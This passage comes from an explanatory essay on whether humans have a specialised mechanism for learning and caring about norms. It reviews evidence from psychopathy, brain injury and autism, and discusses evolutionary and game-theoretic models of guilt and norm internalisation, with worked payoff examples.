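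This flexibility also makes the theory harder to test, because hiding, apologising, helping, blaming somebody else and attacking can all count as ways to limit the damage. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out which response the system should produce in each situation.

### Shame and norms

If Sznycer and his colleagues are right, shame has a mechanism specialised for reputation. Breaking a norm would be only one of many triggers, along with being ugly or missing the target in a throwing game.

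The anthropologist Daniel Fessler gives norms a larger role. He thinks humans have an older form of shame, triggered by being subordinate, and a newer form that is triggered by breaking a norm and encourages people to conform. Robertson and colleagues point out that students who had given everything can hardly have broken a norm of cooperation. Fessler could answer that rejection by the whole group triggered the older form. Robertson and colleagues accept that they didn't design their experiments to decide between evolutionary theories.

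The two theories differ in how they can explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. If shame depends on the chance of being found out, it should be weak in someone who is sure of staying anonymous. It would then do little to explain why most participants waited at an imaginary traffic light when nobody could identify them. Shame at failing one's own standards could help explain this, but only in people who had already adopted the rule as their own.

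## What psychopathy, brain injury and autism show about separate parts

Most people who know a norm also want to follow it and feel bad about breaking it, so their behaviour doesn't show whether these abilities depend on separate mechanisms. People who lack one of them are more informative. If a man knows he shouldn't keep a borrowed bicycle but feels no guilt about keeping it, then knowing the norm isn't enough to produce guilt.

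But knowing a rule and feeling guilty about breaking it might both depend on the same general ability, with guilt needing more of it. Researchers could exclude this explanation by also finding the opposite case, someone who feels guilty about breaking rules but has trouble working out what the rules are. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

Even a double dissociation wouldn't show that either mechanism is specialised for norms. People can know something without acting on it, whatever the subject. Many smokers, for example, know that cigarettes cause cancer and carry on smoking. To show that someone has lost a norm-specific mechanism, researchers need evidence that she still learns normally from other rewards and penalties and still cares about other goals.

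### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually assess it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which an interviewer scores 20 items from 0 to 2. One item is a lack of remorse or guilt, so it is unsurprising that people who score high on the checklist tend to feel little guilt. It is less clear whether they also lack knowledge of norms.

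In 1995 James Blair put the standard questions about moral and conventional violations to ten psychopathic inmates and ten others. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral violations, such as hitting someone, much like conventional ones, such as talking in class. Instead, they treated conventional violations like moral ones. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that they tended to say no violation would be acceptable, even if someone allowed it. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, cites the experiment as evidence that psychopaths see moral rules as merely conventional, but their answers don't fit that reading. Inmates who hope for release have an obvious reason to sound strict about every rule.

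Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a task that made this strategy useless. They told 109 offenders that half the acts on a list were moral violations and half were conventional ones, and asked them to sort the two. An offender who called everything a moral violation would get half the answers wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders did, but IQ did. Some individual components of psychopathy also predicted performance, so the result doesn't rule out every link. It is still much stronger evidence than Blair's, because the task was better and the study had more than five times as many participants.

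A psychopath might still sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people condemn. Prinz quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who thought psychopaths "say the words, but they cannot understand". *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which some people judged whether certain acts were acceptable to them personally, and others judged whether society would find them acceptable. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's, so their knowledge of norms may be good but not entirely normal.

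Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders stories in which someone harmed another person on purpose, tried to but failed, or caused harm by accident. The psychopathic offenders differed from the others only in judging the accidents more acceptable. The researchers think they did so because the victims' suffering affected them less.

### How distress might teach a child not to hit

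Blair's 1995 experiment tested a theory about how children learn that hurting people is wrong. Many animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. Blair proposed that humans have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which responds to signs of distress such as a sad face or crying.

Suppose a boy hits his sister and she cries. The mechanism makes him stop and feel bad. After this happens a few times, just thinking about hitting her makes him feel bad, and he comes to regard hitting as wrong even if his teacher allows it. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so he regards it as wrong only because there is a rule against it. A boy without the mechanism would have no such reason to treat the two rules differently.

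Nichols objected that seeing sad faces is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning a norm. People are often distressed when nobody has done anything wrong. A boy who sees earthquake victims crying may be very upset, but he doesn't conclude that the earthquake broke a norm. People also learn many norms without seeing anyone look sad. *Norms with feeling* (Nichols, 2002) reports an experiment in which people distinguished disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, from conventional violations in the same ways that they distinguish moral violations from conventional ones.

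Nichols concludes that to distinguish moral from conventional violations, people need both to know which acts are prohibited and to respond emotionally to some of them. Blair could reply that his mechanism was meant to explain only norms about harm. That would answer the objection about disgusting acts but not the one about the earthquake, because the boy would still need some way of knowing which kinds of distress are a sign of wrongdoing.

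The experiment with 109 offenders is a problem for Nichols as well as Blair. If people need emotions to distinguish moral from conventional violations, the most psychopathic offenders should have been worse at it. Nichols could say that these offenders' emotions were weak rather than absent, or that they had learned the right answers without having the usual emotional response.

Prinz doubts that Blair's mechanism exists. He suggests that other people's distress may upset us because it signals danger, as the sight of a snake does. He argues that people hold back in play fights because they like their opponents. These explanations are plausible, but he doesn't test them against Blair's.

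### A narrow fault or a general one

Even if psychopaths don't learn from other people's distress, the fault might lie in how they learn from anything unpleasant. The equation for learning from smiles and frowns shows how this general fault would differ from one specific to distress. If the learning rate is 0.3 and the boy's sister cries three times, each counting as −1, the value he expects from hitting her falls from 0 to about −0.66.

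A second boy hardly notices crying, so it counts as only −0.1, and the value falls to about −0.07. For a third boy, crying counts as −1 but the learning rate is 0.03, so the value falls to about −0.09. Both boys will probably go on hitting their sisters, but the second would quickly learn not to touch a hot stove, while the third would keep getting burned.

Psychopaths seem to have some of the third boy's problem. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* reports that they have severe difficulty with aversive conditioning, such as learning to fear a tone that comes before a shock, and with instrumental learning, which is learning from the results of one's actions. In later work, Blair argues that psychopathy impairs decisions based on reinforcement, including moral ones. Psychopathy is therefore weak evidence for a norm-specific mechanism, because general difficulty learning from bad outcomes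 could explain much of the missing guilt. Psychopaths can still learn what the norms are by hearing people talk about them.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is on the lower inner surface of the front of the brain, above the eyes. People who injure it as adults often become tactless, irresponsible and indifferent to others, even when their intelligence is unaffected. IEET, a technology think tank, describes a study of six such patients who still had full knowledge of social norms. Earlier studies had linked such damage to reduced compassion, shame and guilt.

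In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* (2009), Krajbich and colleagues tried to measure the loss. They had six patients play games that included a dictator game and a trust game, and fitted the patients' choices to a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. A standard version is:

U = M − e × max(0, N − M) − g × max(0, M − N)

M is the player's own money and N is the other player's. The parameter e, for envy, is how much the player minds being behind, and g, for guilt, is how much she minds being ahead. Suppose she has 10 units to divide. Her utility is 10 − 10g if she keeps everything and 5 if she shares equally, so she prefers to keep everything if g is below 0.5.

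The patients gave away less than the comparison group and were less trustworthy, and their estimated sensitivity to guilt was significantly lower. Their expectations of what other people would do were normal, and their choices weren't just more erratic. So they seem to have understood how people behave without feeling the usual pull to do the same.

But g measures guilt only if guilt is why people dislike being ahead. A player could have a low g because she doesn't feel sorry for the other player or doesn't care about equality. Unlike the guilt-aversion formula, this one doesn't include what the other player expects. So the study gives better evidence that the patients were less generous than it does about why.

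Patients with this damage don't lose all their social emotions. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* found that patients risked more money than other people in a trust game but not in a game of chance, so they may worry less about betrayal.

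If rejecting an unfair offer enforces a norm, these patients became more inclined to punish but less inclined to comply. That is a problem for Sripada and Stich, who expect every rule in the norm database to motivate both compliance and punishment. They could reply that the patients had trouble controlling ordinary anger, which doesn't require a norm.

### Injury in infancy

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described a 20-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike most patients injured as adults, they also did badly on tests of moral and social reasoning.

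The contrast suggests that a person needs this part of the brain to learn norms in childhood, but not to remember them later. Sripada and Stich could say that the early injuries impaired both the acquisition mechanism and the execution mechanism. A supporter of general-purpose learning could say that children who learn poorly from approval and disapproval will not learn much about norms. We can't tell which explanation is right from only two patients, whose injuries also differed. The patients' poor reasoning about dilemmas also doesn't prove that they didn't know the rules, because justifying an answer takes more than knowing the rules.

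### Larger studies of brain injury

Most studies of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have had fewer than ten patients. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested 25, as well as 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants chose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handle hard for two to ten credits. They worked for themselves on half the trials and for an anonymous stranger on the other half.

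The 25 patients earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group did, but about as much for themselves, so they hadn't simply lost interest in rewards. But they were less sensitive than healthy people to how much effort a choice required, even when working for themselves. Damage close to the midline went with less willingness to help, and damage further to the side with relatively more. An average over six patients could therefore depend heavily on where their injuries were.

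Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, studied learning in 28 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, 21 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. Participants chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points earned money for the participant, for a stranger or for nobody.

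Patients with ventromedial damage learned less accurately for the stranger than for nobody, while neither comparison group showed a significant difference. This looks like a specific problem with learning to benefit others, but the patients also had more general difficulty. Even when they played for themselves, their odds of choosing correctly were about half those of healthy people, according to the supplementary results from Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues. The ventromedial patients' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of patients with damage elsewhere for any of the three recipients.

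Neither experiment involved a norm, since nobody told participants they ought to earn money for a stranger. The results support a distinction between benefiting oneself and benefiting others, but a person can care about others without caring about rules, and vice versa.

### Autism

Many autistic people find it hard to work out what someone else believes or intends. Blair (1996) found that autistic children nevertheless distinguished moral from conventional rules, including those who failed standard tests of understanding false beliefs. This is evidence against the idea that people need this ability to understand norms.

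Tiziana Zalla and colleagues (2011) obtained a similar result with autistic adults, who distinguished conventional violations from harmful and disgusting ones. But they considered disgusting acts as serious as harmful ones, and had difficulty explaining moral rules in terms of people's welfare. They seem to have known that certain acts were forbidden without fully sharing other people's view of why.

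Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) found that autistic adults gave less weight than others to a person's innocent intentions when judging accidental harm, even though they had passed a test of understanding false beliefs. They may have had difficulty using what they knew about the person's mind when the harm was more obvious.

Young and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders made the opposite error, judging accidents too leniently. The two results suggest that people need both concern for the victim and attention to intent to make moral judgements, and that either can be weak when the other is not. But people also use both abilities to comfort a friend or understand a joke, so neither is specialised for norms.

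Autism may also separate concern for reputation from other motives for good behaviour. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) found that most people gave more to charity when someone was watching, but autistic adults gave about the same amount either way. They apparently had reasons to give that didn't depend on being seen. None of these studies had more than a few dozen autistic participants, and autistic people differ so much from one another that the results may not apply to most of them.

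### What a norm-specific loss would look like

The clinical evidence supports a separation between knowing norms and being motivated to follow them. Adults with ventromedial damage are the clearest cases, because many knew and followed the norms before they were injured. But the evidence includes no patient who has lost only the ability to process norms. The participants with psychopathy have wider problems with learning, those with brain injuries have wider problems with making decisions, and the autistic participants have difficulties with understanding other people's minds that go well beyond rules.

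To find such a patient, researchers would need two tasks that differed only in whether they involved a norm. In the first, participants might watch villagers react to people eating various berries and work out which berries the village forbids. In the second, they would see the same number of equally strong reactions and work out which berries taste bad. A patient who could do only the second task would be good evidence of a mechanism specialised for norms, particularly if other patients could do only the first. Researchers could test motivation similarly, by comparing how much participants would give up to follow the village's rule with how much they would give up to avoid the bad taste.

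Failing to find such a patient wouldn't prove that no specialised mechanism exists. The injuries that Gueguen and colleagues mapped had an average volume of 2.7 cubic centimetres, enough to damage several neighbouring mechanisms at once. In *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021) doubt that a sharp boundary separates social from non-social thinking, but point out that neurons specialised for social information could be mixed with others in the same circuit. A natural injury would be unlikely to destroy only those neurons.

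## How a norm system and guilt could have evolved

Natural brain injuries are too crude to settle whether people have a mechanism specialised for norms, so supporters of an inherited norm system also argue from evolution. They have to explain how people who learned norms readily, made some sacrifices to follow them and felt bad about breaking them could have left more descendants than people who didn't.

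### How norms could have changed genes

In gene-culture coevolution, what people learn from one another changes which genes are useful, and those genes in turn change what people learn. In the standard example, some societies began keeping dairy animals, which gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, and the genes for digesting it spread. Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, propose that norms changed the human mind in a similar way.

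In their account, our ancestors began sometime in the last two million years to build up know-how about tools, fire and food that no individual could have worked out alone. People benefited from learning from others, especially from successful people and from the majority. As group members copied one another, more of life came to depend on doing things the same way, such as camping in the same place or using the same gesture for a viper. Later, groups also began to punish people who did things differently, refuse to help them or damage their reputations.

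Such penalties can keep almost any behaviour going. In the fishing village, suppose that walking round a net takes 2 units of effort, and that the neighbours' reactions to stepping over it are as bad as 5 units of effort. People are then better off walking round, whether the rule protects the nets or is pure superstition. They are also better off learning the rule quickly. A girl who has to get into trouble four times before she learns it suffers the equivalent of 20 units, which she would have avoided by learning it from seeing a boy get shouted at.

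If such differences between people are partly genetic, selection will favour people who learn norms quickly. It won't favour any particular norm, because the next village may have no rule about nets but a strict one about burials. This would produce roughly what Sripada and Stich describe, which is inherited machinery for learning local rules.

Chudek and Henrich think guilt and shame both evolved because they protect people's reputations. Shame discourages people from acts that would damage their reputations, and guilt moves them to repair the damage. Internalising norms protects people from their own miscalculations, since a villager who breaks a rule against stepping over nets whenever she thinks nobody is looking will sometimes be seen.

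Penalties can also sustain harmful norms. Chudek and Henrich mention reshaping infants' skulls and eating dead relatives, which can spread disease. They explain why so many norms are still useful by cultural group selection, in which groups with more useful norms win wars, grow faster, attract migrants or get copied by their neighbours. Selection between groups usually has little effect on genes, because migration mixes them. But migrants tend to adopt local norms, so groups can stay culturally different.

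Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that researchers have relied too heavily on cultural group selection. They propose that the design of rules depends in important part on who can enforce them. The two explanations differ on which norms spread, but under either one children would face penalties for breaking norms, so either process could favour good norm learners.

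Penalties may not have come first, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Birch argues that the core of norm psychology evolved for passing on complex skills such as toolmaking. An apprentice can need a sense of the right way to strike a stone even if nobody will punish her for striking it wrongly. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* emphasises partner choice instead. Where people depend on sharing meat and honey, they do well to choose partners who find sharing rewarding in itself, which gives those partners an advantage. Motives are hard to see, so a partner's display of goodwill is convincing only if it requires a sacrifice.

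Each of these accounts explains why selection would have favoured people who were good with norms, but none establishes what selection changed. The "Small Ordinary" changes that Heyes favours, such as a greater liking for approval, would also have helped the girl learn the net rule quickly. Chudek and Henrich cite evidence that following norms activates the brain's reward circuits, but people who had merely learned to enjoy compliance should show the same activity.

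### Why it could pay to care about a norm

Learning norms has an obvious benefit, but the benefit of caring about them is less clear, because someone who didn't care could comply when it suited her and cheat when it didn't. Gintis (2003) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* that people pursue whatever they happen to want, rather than as many descendants as possible, and that natural selection adjusts those wants too slowly to keep up with rapid cultural change. A person who can take on new goals from her society can adjust within a lifetime.

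In Gintis's model, a gene has two versions, and only people with at least one copy of the first version can internalise norms. This ability requires extra mental equipment, which reduces a person's fitness (her relative number of surviving children) by a small proportion u. A useful norm, such as good hygiene, raises fitness by a proportion t. An altruistic norm, such as bravery in defence of the group, lowers the follower's own fitness by a proportion s. In his simulations, u was 0.05, t was 0.3 and s varied between 0.01 and 0.10. The last column of the table uses an s of 0.05.

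| Person | Fitness | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot internalise norms | 1 | 1 |
| Can internalise, but has learned no norm | 1 − u | 0.95 |
| Has internalised only the altruistic norm | (1 − u)(1 − s) | 0.90 |
| Has internalised both norms | (1 − u)(1 + t)(1 − s) | 1.17 |
| Has internalised only the useful norm | (1 − u)(1 + t) | 1.24 |

A person who internalises both the useful norm and the altruistic one has fewer children than someone who internalises only the useful one, but more than someone who can't internalise any norms. Gintis, following Herbert Simon, says the altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the useful one. People can't easily accept one and reject the other, because nothing marks which norms are useful and nobody has time to test them all.

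Altruism should still die out if people without the altruistic norm keep having more children. Gintis prevents this by letting children learn from the wider society as well as from their parents. Suppose nearly everyone is an altruist, altruists have 5% fewer children than non-altruists, and the wider society converts 30% of the children who didn't learn altruism at home. Only 70% of non-altruists' children then remain non-altruists, so the non-altruists' share of the population shrinks each generation to 0.70/0.95, or about 74%, of what it was. In general, altruism lasts if the proportion of these children that society converts is greater than s, the proportion by which altruism reduces the number of children a person has.

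Internalisation has more difficulty getting started. The first person with both the new gene and the useful norm will almost certainly have children with someone who has neither. Each child then has a one in two chance of inheriting the gene and, if she does, a one in two chance of picking up the norm. If couples have two surviving children on average, this couple will have an average of only 0.5 children with both. The combination can spread from one person only if it more than doubles fitness, and with Gintis's numbers it raises fitness by just 23.5%.

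He suggests several ways round this problem. For instance, people may tend to have children with others like themselves, or parents may be more likely to pass on the useful norm than its absence. In his simulations, altruism took over as long as a preference for similar partners initially gave people, on average, at least a 12.5% chance of pairing off with their own type.

Those simulations had 256 groups of 100 people, and the altruistic norms ranged from very harmful to very helpful for the group. Within 100 rounds, the share of people following an altruistic norm rose from 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Gintis made it harder for altruistic norms to spread by assuming that people abandoned theirs whenever they moved to a new group. But the simulations may overstate how reliably harmful norms disappear, since real societies have kept some for a long time.

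The model also assumes that people without the gene never follow the useful norm. If ordinary learning from rewards could teach them to wash, as Heyes would expect, they would get the same benefit without the burden of the extra mental equipment. The gene would then give little advantage, and the altruistic norm could not spread along with it.

### Internalising punishment

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, allow people to internalise norms to different degrees. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, give the basic formula, which in its simplest form is:

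U = (1 − η)π + ηvx

π is the material payoff a person expects, and x is 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she doesn't. The value that the norm places on cooperation is v. Her degree of internalisation, η (eta), runs from 0, for someone who cares only about material payoffs, to 1, for someone who cares only about the norm.

Suppose cooperating would leave a person 0.4 units worse off and v is 1. If η is 0.2, she gains 0.2 in satisfaction from cooperating but loses 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so she doesn't cooperate. If η is 0.3, she gains 0.3 and loses 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so she cooperates.

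Everyone starts with η close to 0. Children inherit their parents' η, with occasional random mutations. People with higher material payoffs have more children, and groups that cooperate more leave more descendant groups. The satisfaction of following a norm doesn't itself produce children, so internalisation can spread only if it changes behaviour in ways that bring material success to individuals or their groups.

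In the full model, people can also give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't cooperate, and a group's norms can promote punishment as well as cooperation. Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishment. Promoting cooperation alone was ineffective. Most people usually ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation. Sometimes a few people were willing to make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few ignored norms altogether.

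Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reran the model with 121 combinations of values for the cooperation and punishment norms, which helps to explain this result. Free riders can exploit people who internalise a norm of cooperation. When cooperation had a value of 1 and punishment 0.5, only about 3% of people ended up cooperating. When the norm favoured punishment strongly enough relative to cooperation, some people became vigilantes, and selfish people then cooperated to avoid punishment. In these cases, more than 80% of people cooperated and 30–50% punished.

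The importance of punishment in the simulations is consistent with Fehr and Gächter's experiment, in which cooperation collapsed when players couldn't punish one another. It is less consistent with evidence that bystanders outside the laboratory rarely make sacrifices to punish strangers. The selfish cooperators also behave like Kelly's driver, who speeds up when no police are around. The simulations are therefore better at explaining why some people want to enforce norms than why most participants waited at an imaginary traffic light.

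Kido and Takezawa also added a tendency to do what most of the group does. This tendency didn't evolve in their simulations if people started with almost none of it, but if they started with a moderate amount, cooperation evolved under many more combinations of norms. Groups often cooperated at first out of conformity and later because of punishment. A general-purpose habit of copying the majority could therefore have made it easier for motives more specific to norms to evolve.

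These results depend on how the simulated societies work. Kido and Takezawa had children start life with random behaviour. When children copied their parents instead, conformity made it too hard for cooperation to emerge once defection was established. Lozano and colleagues added fights, in which the winner rose in rank and took the loser's share of what the group had produced. When differences in rank had a limit, internalisation evolved and many people cooperated. Without one, those at the top lived off the work of those at the bottom, and very little internalisation evolved.

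The formula also treats following a norm as a single source of satisfaction. *Modelling social norms* describes a later model by Gavrilets in which people lose satisfaction separately for going against their own standards, what others approve of, what others do, and what an authority wants. This model is closer to Bicchieri's account of conditional preferences.

### Norms in other apes

If a norm system evolved only after our ancestors separated from those of other apes, the other apes should lack at least part of it. The clearest difference is in punishment by bystanders. In experiments that Zoh and colleagues review, chimpanzees punished those who had wronged them but not those who had wronged somebody else. Children as young as three, however, will give something up to punish someone for wronging another.

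Tomasello finds a similar difference in fairness. After working together for food, children gave more to a partner who had helped than to a free rider, while chimpanzees gave both about the same. Children also accepted a smaller share if an impartial procedure, such as rolling dice, decided it.

Well-known experiments by Frans de Waal and colleagues seemed to show that capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees object to unfair treatment. According to Tomasello, six laboratories using stricter controls failed to replicate the result in capuchins, and three studies from one laboratory failed to replicate it in chimpanzees.

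Behaviour that looks like commitment can also be interpreted in different ways. When food interrupts two bonobos grooming each other and one leaves, that bonobo afterwards goes back to grooming more often than it takes up any other activity. Some researchers take this as a sign of joint commitment. Tomasello replies that the bonobo may just like grooming.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews and her colleagues are more willing to attribute norms to animals. Westra and Andrews's broad definition of a normative regularity doesn't require bystanders to punish anyone, so it could include chimpanzees leaving one another's food alone because owners retaliate against thieves. Westra and Andrews also suggest that some norms emerge from repeated interactions among group members and aren't stored in any individual's mind.

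Chimpanzees don't punish on behalf of strangers, but people outside the laboratory rarely do either, so this is weak evidence that chimpanzees have no norms. However, if the definition of a norm also covers marching crickets, finding norms in animals is easy and doesn't show whether animals and humans share any of the mechanisms.

Whether other animals could have a norm system like the human one depends on how people store norms. If people store them as sentences in a natural language such as English, no other animal can have such a system. If they store them as maps of which actions bring rewards in which situations, as Colombo proposes, many animals could have something similar.

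Evidence of internalisation would be more informative than evidence of retaliation or conformity, because an animal that follows a norm for the norm's own sake should keep following it when no other animal can react. In 2003, Gintis knew of no confirmed case outside humans, but thought this might be because researchers hadn't looked. He thought dogs were the most likely candidates, because humans have domesticated them for so long.

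The comparisons make it likely that humans have inherited some social motives that other apes lack or have only weakly, but they don't show that these motives are specific to norms. Sympathy for victims or an interest in cooperative partners could also make people punish on others' behalf. As with guilt, children's upbringing could also explain part of the difference between humans and other apes.

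### Guilt and the repair of cooperation

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive. Two people who regularly exchange favours both gain, but each is tempted to take a favour and give nothing back. If cheating feels bad enough, a person resists the temptation and keeps her partner. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au found that uncooperative players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more after the experimenters made them feel guilty.

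Guilt can also help after someone has done harm, by moving them to apologise. Suppose a woman has cheated her partner, and the two have nine more chances to exchange favours. Each favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives 2 to the receiver. Her partner will help again only if she apologises, and will forgive her every time she does. A sincere woman apologises once and cooperates from then on, while a fraud apologises and cheats again every round.

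| Cost of each apology | Sincere woman's total | Fraud's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 |
| 1.5 | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 | 18 − 13.5 = 4.5 |
| 10 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 18 − 90 = −72 |

An apology works best when it requires a moderate sacrifice, or when people can tell real remorse from fake. People who fake remorse do better than those who feel it if the sacrifice is too small, while too large a sacrifice makes even a sincere person better off walking away with nothing than apologizing.

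The philosopher Cailin O'Connor used evolutionary models in *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016) to argue that guilt can benefit people before and after they behave badly. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), she and Sarita Rosenstock modelled players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who sometimes defect by mistake and can then apologise. Guilty apology was more likely to evolve when partners interacted over long periods, when apologising lowered a player's payoff by a small or moderate amount, and when guilt was hard to fake.

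The philosophers Michael Deem and Grant Ramsey point out that guilt can harm the people who feel it. They think selection between groups may explain guilt better than its benefits to individuals do. Whether group selection is necessary depends on whether people who feel guilt get enough back from those they deal with to make up for this harm. A more detailed model can help answer that question.

### A game with guilt

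*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can cooperate by giving up points so that her partner gains more than she loses. Suppose she gives up 1 point, her partner gains 2, and the game lasts ten rounds. If both players cooperate, each gains 2 − 1 = 1 point per round. If neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, she loses 1 and the other player gains 2.

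A "reformer" defects in the first round, feels guilty, and then cooperates in every later round. Guilt lowers her payoff by 1, which represents self-punishment. When two reformers meet, each earns 0 in the first round, loses 1 to guilt, and then earns 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 8.

When a reformer meets a guiltless defector, she again earns 0 and loses 1 to guilt in the first round. She then cooperates in the remaining nine rounds while the defector never does, and loses 1 each time. She finishes with −10, while the defector gains 2 in each of those nine rounds and finishes with 18.

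This problem remains however many reformers there are. Suppose everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and a proportion p of the people a player meets are reformers. A reformer earns 8p − 10(1 − p) = 18p − 10 on average, and a defector earns 18p, so the reformer always earns 10 less. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes the same difficulty in an earlier version of the model, where players who felt guilty regardless of their partners' attitudes lost out to guiltless ones.

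A "selective reformer" avoids it by not feeling guilty toward defectors who feel no guilt themselves. She keeps defecting against them, and neither player gains anything from the other. With another selective reformer, she feels guilty and reforms.

Selective guilt requires a player to observe her partner and signal her own guilt, so Cimpeanu and colleagues add a social cost, k. The conditions they derive imply that two selective reformers each incur this cost only once, while a selective reformer who meets a guiltless defector incurs it in all ten rounds, presumably because she has to keep checking whether he has started to feel guilty.

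| Player | Partner | Player's total | Total if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | Reformer | 8 | 8 |
| Reformer | Defector | −10 | −10 |
| Defector | Reformer | 18 | 18 |
| Selective reformer | Selective reformer | 8 − k | 7.9 |
| Selective reformer | Defector | −10k | −1 |
| Defector | Selective reformer | 0 | 0 |
| Defector | Defector | 0 | 0 |

In a population of only selective reformers and defectors, selective reformers do better once they make up about 11% of the population if k is 0.1. If the two types are equally common, selective reformers do better as long as k is below 8/11, or about 0.73. Above that, checking defectors reduces their payoff so much that defectors do better.

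The success of selective reformers is temporary. Once defectors are rare, ordinary reformers do slightly better because they avoid the social cost. As ordinary reformers become common, defectors return to exploit them. Selective reformers can then replace the defectors, and the cycle repeats.

The model also includes people who feel guilty but never change. If guilt lowers their payoff less than cooperating would, they do better to keep defecting and put up with the guilt. But if guilt lowers payoffs much more than cooperation does, people who cooperate from the start do better than those who cooperate only after feeling guilty, and defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators. When everyone could meet everyone else and the social cost was low enough, selective guilt did best when guilt lowered payoffs about as much as cooperation did. Guilt that ignored the partner's attitude didn't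 evolve.

### When guilty people have guilty neighbours

People don't usually deal with everyone in their society equally often. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore put 900 players on a grid, where each played only with her four nearest neighbours. If a straight border separates reformers from defectors, a reformer at the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, so she earns 3 × 8 − 10 = 14. The defector facing her has one reformer and three defectors as neighbours, so he earns 18. The reformer has nearly caught up, but the defector still earns more.

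If the benefit of cooperation rises from 2 to 4, two reformers earn 26 each, while a defector earns 36 from a reformer, who still loses 10. A reformer at the border deals with three reformers and one defector, so it earns 3 × 26 − 10 = 68. The defector there earns only 36, so reform will tend to spread. Guilt can then survive without any checking, because most of a reformer's dealings are with other reformers.

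The full simulations, which included all six types of player, were more complicated but supported the same conclusion. On the grid, with a benefit of 2 and little or no social cost, selective reformers dominated when the cost of guilt was between about 1 and 8. Ordinary reformers survived in some conditions where checking was costly. They did even better in networks where a few people had very many connections, and became fairly common there when the benefit was 4.

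The simulations also bear on Deem and Ramsey's argument, because guilt spread in them without whole groups replacing other groups. It spread because individual players with guilty neighbours often earned more than those around them. Group selection may still have helped guilt to evolve, but the model gives reason to doubt that it was necessary.

### What the models can and cannot prove

The guilt game shows that players can benefit from feeling bad and reforming, given certain partners, losses and patterns of contact. It doesn't show that guilt is innate. Taken literally, the model describes guilt spreading by imitation, since the players in the simulations don't have children. A player compares her earnings with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if it earned more. With the settings that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, an advantage of one point gives a 73% chance of copying.

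Similar equations can often describe genes that spread because their carriers have more children, so biologists and psychologists can use such a model whether they think guilt is inherited or learned. Gintis does include genes for internalisation, as do Gavrilets and Richerson, but they all assume those genes exist and ask whether they would spread, so a simulation in which the genes spread isn't evidence that anyone carries them.

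The models are equally uninformative about the mechanism. In the guilt game, "guilt" is a subtraction of 1 followed by a change of behaviour. A player who reformed because she feared losing her partner, or because her parents had taught her to punish herself, would earn the same as one with a specialised guilt programme. The game also doesn't distinguish harming someone from breaking a norm, since defecting against a cooperator does both.

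The benefits depend on meeting the same partner again. In a game of two rounds, a pair of reformers with a benefit of 2 would only break even, and in a single round they would only lose by feeling guilty. Yet people in the electric shock experiments felt guilty about hurting anonymous partners. Their guilt could be an evolved response misfiring in an unusual setting, or a habit carried over from dealings with family and friends.

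The model makes one testable prediction, which is that people should feel less guilty about wronging someone who has wronged them and shows no remorse. Adults could have learned this from experience, so it would be more useful to test three-year-olds, who already try to repair harm they have caused. Researchers could compare children whose experience with unrepentant playmates differs widely. If guilt toward such playmates were reduced by about the same amount in all the children, that would be some evidence that this tendency is inherited.

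## Artificial agents that learn norms

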